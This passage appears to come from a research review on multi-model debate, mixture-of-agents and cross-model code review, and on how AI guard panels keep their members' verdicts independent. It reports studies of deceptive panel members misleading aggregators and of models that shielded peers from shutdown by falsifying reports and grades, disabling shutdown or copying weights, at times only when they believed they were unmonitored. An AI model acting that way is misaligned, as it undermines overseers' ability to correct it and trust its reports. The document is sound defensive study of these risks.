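Debate can also lead judges to abandon correct verdicts. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that when copies of a small Qwen judge disagreed, a judge with the right verdict changed it in 35% to 40% of cases. The best debating panel of different models, all from the Qwen family, scored 84.5%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone.

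### When mixed debate helps

Debate between different models sometimes corrects far more errors than it causes. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, a mixed team of Llama and Ministral models scored 62% on the arithmetic after debating, compared with 39% for an all-Llama team and 21% for an all-Ministral team. When the mixed team's members revised their answers separately, the team scored only 50%, so the exchange itself seems to have helped.

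*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna et al., 2026) found an even larger effect on hard mathematics problems. Replacing one of three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reduced the share of answer changes that ended in a wrong answer from 89% to 35% in the first round of revision. By the end of the debate, accuracy had risen from 42% to 71%. gpt-oss-120b is probably much better at mathematics than Llama, so the result doesn't show that a different but equally able model would help as much.

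*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories that help explain why results differ. In one, each model treats every answer it reads as another vote for that option. If the group gives the right answer 60% of the time, on average 60% of what its members read supports that answer, so expected accuracy stays at 60%. In the other, debate can beat a vote if at least one initial response strongly reflects the correct idea. This depends mainly on whether the other members can recognise a correct argument, which may be easier in arithmetic, where they can check each step, than in common sense or in deciding whether a request is harmful.

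Reviews of the wider evidence disagree about how much mixing models helps. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which debate among copies of one model often failed to beat voting using the same amount of computation, and identifies mixing models as the most consistently helpful factor. In the tests in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), however, most mixed debates scored between the worst and best debates among copies. Both findings can be true if mixing helps mainly when it adds a better model.

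An honest model from another family can also protect a panel that contains a deceptive member. Nilayam and colleagues told one of three Llamas to argue for a wrong answer. On problems that both honest members had initially solved, at least one of the two ended up wrong 31% of the time. Replacing one honest Llama with gpt-oss-120b cut this to 6%. Some of the improvement may have come from gpt-oss-120b rarely changing its own right answers, since it now counted as one of the two honest members.

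If the outsider was deceptive, final accuracy among the honest members fell to 22%. Compared with the 42% for three honest Llamas, adding an outsider raised accuracy by 29 points if it was honest and lowered it by 20 if it was deceptive. On these figures, adding one raises accuracy on average if the chance that it is deceptive is below 29/49, or about 59%. By Nilayam and colleagues' own measure, the share of changes that end in a wrong answer, the limit is about 98%. But that share was already 89% among honest Llamas, so it could rise by at most 11 points however much harm a deceptive outsider did.

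### Mixture-of-agents

In a mixture-of-agents, one deceptive member can do more damage than in a vote, because the aggregator reads its arguments and may repeat them in the final answer. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a system with seven models in three layers. Three models wrote drafts, three more read those drafts and wrote new ones, and an aggregator produced the final answer. The first two layers mixed models such as WizardLM, Llama and Mixtral.

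The models answered multiple-choice questions about a long passage. The aggregator never saw the passage, and in the most vulnerable set-up each of the other models had only part of it. With honest members, the system was right 92.8% of the time. When one second-layer model argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% the aggregator scored by guessing without help. Removing the deceptive model raised accuracy by 45 points, even though the system lost that model's part of the passage.

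The effect was smaller when every model except the aggregator had the whole passage. One deceptive model then lowered accuracy from 98% to 72% with a small Llama aggregator, and from 99% to 92% with the largest. An aggregator that could check claims against the passage would probably lose even less accuracy.

Honest models can also pass deception on. When all three first-layer models were deceptive and the rest were honest, accuracy fell to 23%. Accuracy was 64% when the three deceptive models were instead in the second layer and had read honest drafts. An operator who checks only the last models before the aggregator could therefore miss the source of the deception.

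A single deceptive member also lowered the mixture's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, the test of everyday requests that Li and colleagues used, from 49.2% to 37.9%. That is about the same as its Llama aggregator working alone. A larger aggregator did not reduce the drop on this test. These experiments measured answer quality, so they don't show how often a deceptive member could get harmful text past an aggregator with safety training.

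### Cross-model review

Review needs less interaction, since only the reviewer reads the other model's work. Reviews by different models find different faults, but so do repeated reviews by the same model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that models from two families each found faults in the same code that the other missed, but notes that neither family's review was repeated.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared adding a second model with running the same model again. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a total of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. This is direct evidence that a reviewer from a different model family can catch errors that another review by the same model misses.

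But much of the mixed pair's advantage came from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer on this test. It found 64 errors alone, while the second Claude review found at most 37. The two models in the mixed pair missed 65 of the same errors, about 1.2 times as many as would be expected if their misses were independent. For the two Claude reviews, the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.2, so the mixed pair was no closer to independence by this measure. Two GPT-5.4 reviews also did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Of the 145 errors for which Song could compare them, the GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82.

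Reviewers from another family also raise some false alarms of their own. Song attributed about 9% of the cross-family reviewers' false alarms to gaps or biases in their knowledge. Most of these wrongly claimed that a real feature or tool used by Claude did not exist. A program matched findings to the planted errors and classified the false alarms, so all these counts are approximate.

A reviewer that can rewrite the work may also introduce errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running any code, and kept or replaced it.

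| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT's programs, it fixed 26 and broke 5, but when GPT reviewed Claude's, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Neither order beat Claude working alone, which cost about half as much as having Claude review GPT's work. A critic such as GitHub's rubber duck can comment on code but not change it, so it cannot break good code directly, though the writer may still accept its bad advice.

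### Models that shield other models

A reviewer may also approve bad work to protect the model that produced it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks in which following instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown without being told to, for example by introducing errors into their reports, disabling the shutdown process or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. Rates varied widely by model and situation, up to 99%.

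*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, describes the tests. In one, a model graded 20 answers from another AI agent that the researchers had designed to fail. The agent would be shut down if it scored below a threshold. The grader could also see a record of its past work with the agent, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Graders generally gave more protection to agents with a better record. The replication confirmed the direction of this effect but not its size, and its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points.

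Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some graders also scored accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and altered scores when they did not. An operator who tests a reviewer openly might therefore see less leniency than the reviewer shows in use.

Neither account shows whether models protect members of their own family more than other models. But in the replication, models protected a human colleague from being fired about as much as they protected an AI agent from shutdown. If the behaviour doesn't depend on the colleague being an AI, a reviewer model from another company may well show it too. The tests made the consequences of a bad grade explicit, and an ordinary reviewer that doesn't know them would have less reason to alter its verdict.

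### Ways to preserve independence

The easiest remedy is to record every member's answer before any member reads another's. A guard panel could then let discussion add blocks but never remove them. The panel would miss no more harmful requests than without discussion, though it might refuse more harmless ones. People need the same precaution because, as Ghanem points out, someone who sees a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

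If members must debate, the designer can make them harder to sway. *HCP-MAD* (2026) instructs each model to change its answer only after finding a specific error in its own reasoning, and later adds voters that have not seen the debate. The new voters are probably the stronger protection, because a model that is already going to change its answer may invent an error to justify the change, as Batra and colleagues' results with interrupted models suggest.

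Training may work better than instructions. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a mixed group of two Qwen models trained for debate gained an average of 5.0 points from debating. It is unclear whether such training would help models from different companies.

Hiding who wrote an answer removes another source of influence. Batra and colleagues showed each model another agent's answer, unchanged but labelled as the model's own earlier answer. The label multiplied the odds that the model would choose that answer over its actual earlier one by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. A reviewer that doesn't know the author, the author's history or the consequences of a bad grade also has less reason to protect the author. But hiding names may not be enough, because Ghanem cites evidence that models can recognise their own writing.

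Hiding who wrote each answer also has a drawback, because members can't take each other's track records into account. The models in Batra and colleagues' experiment gave more weight to an agent described as having a good track record, which is sensible if the description is true. A designer can keep track records out of the discussion and use them afterwards to give reliable members more weight in the vote.

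Keeping minority verdicts conflicts with the best defence against a deceptive member. Wolf and colleagues sorted the drafts into two groups by meaning and passed only the larger group to the aggregator. This raised accuracy on the reading task from 44% to 82% and recovered the whole loss on AlpacaEval. But the same filter would discard a correct warning if only one member raised it. A guard panel should keep lone warnings and use such a filter only where a false claim is more dangerous than a missing one. Gradient Institute goes further and recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign.

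Persuasive text doesn't change the result of a test or formal proof. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a complete set of tests could have been used to choose between each draft and its revision. With Claude and GPT as writer and reviewer, in either order, 109 of the 116 problems (94.0%) would then have had a correct solution, compared with 91.4% for Claude alone. Ghanem argues that formal proofs and programs that analyse code can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. Few such checks exist for deciding whether a request is harmful, so a guard panel depends much more on its members reaching their verdicts separately.
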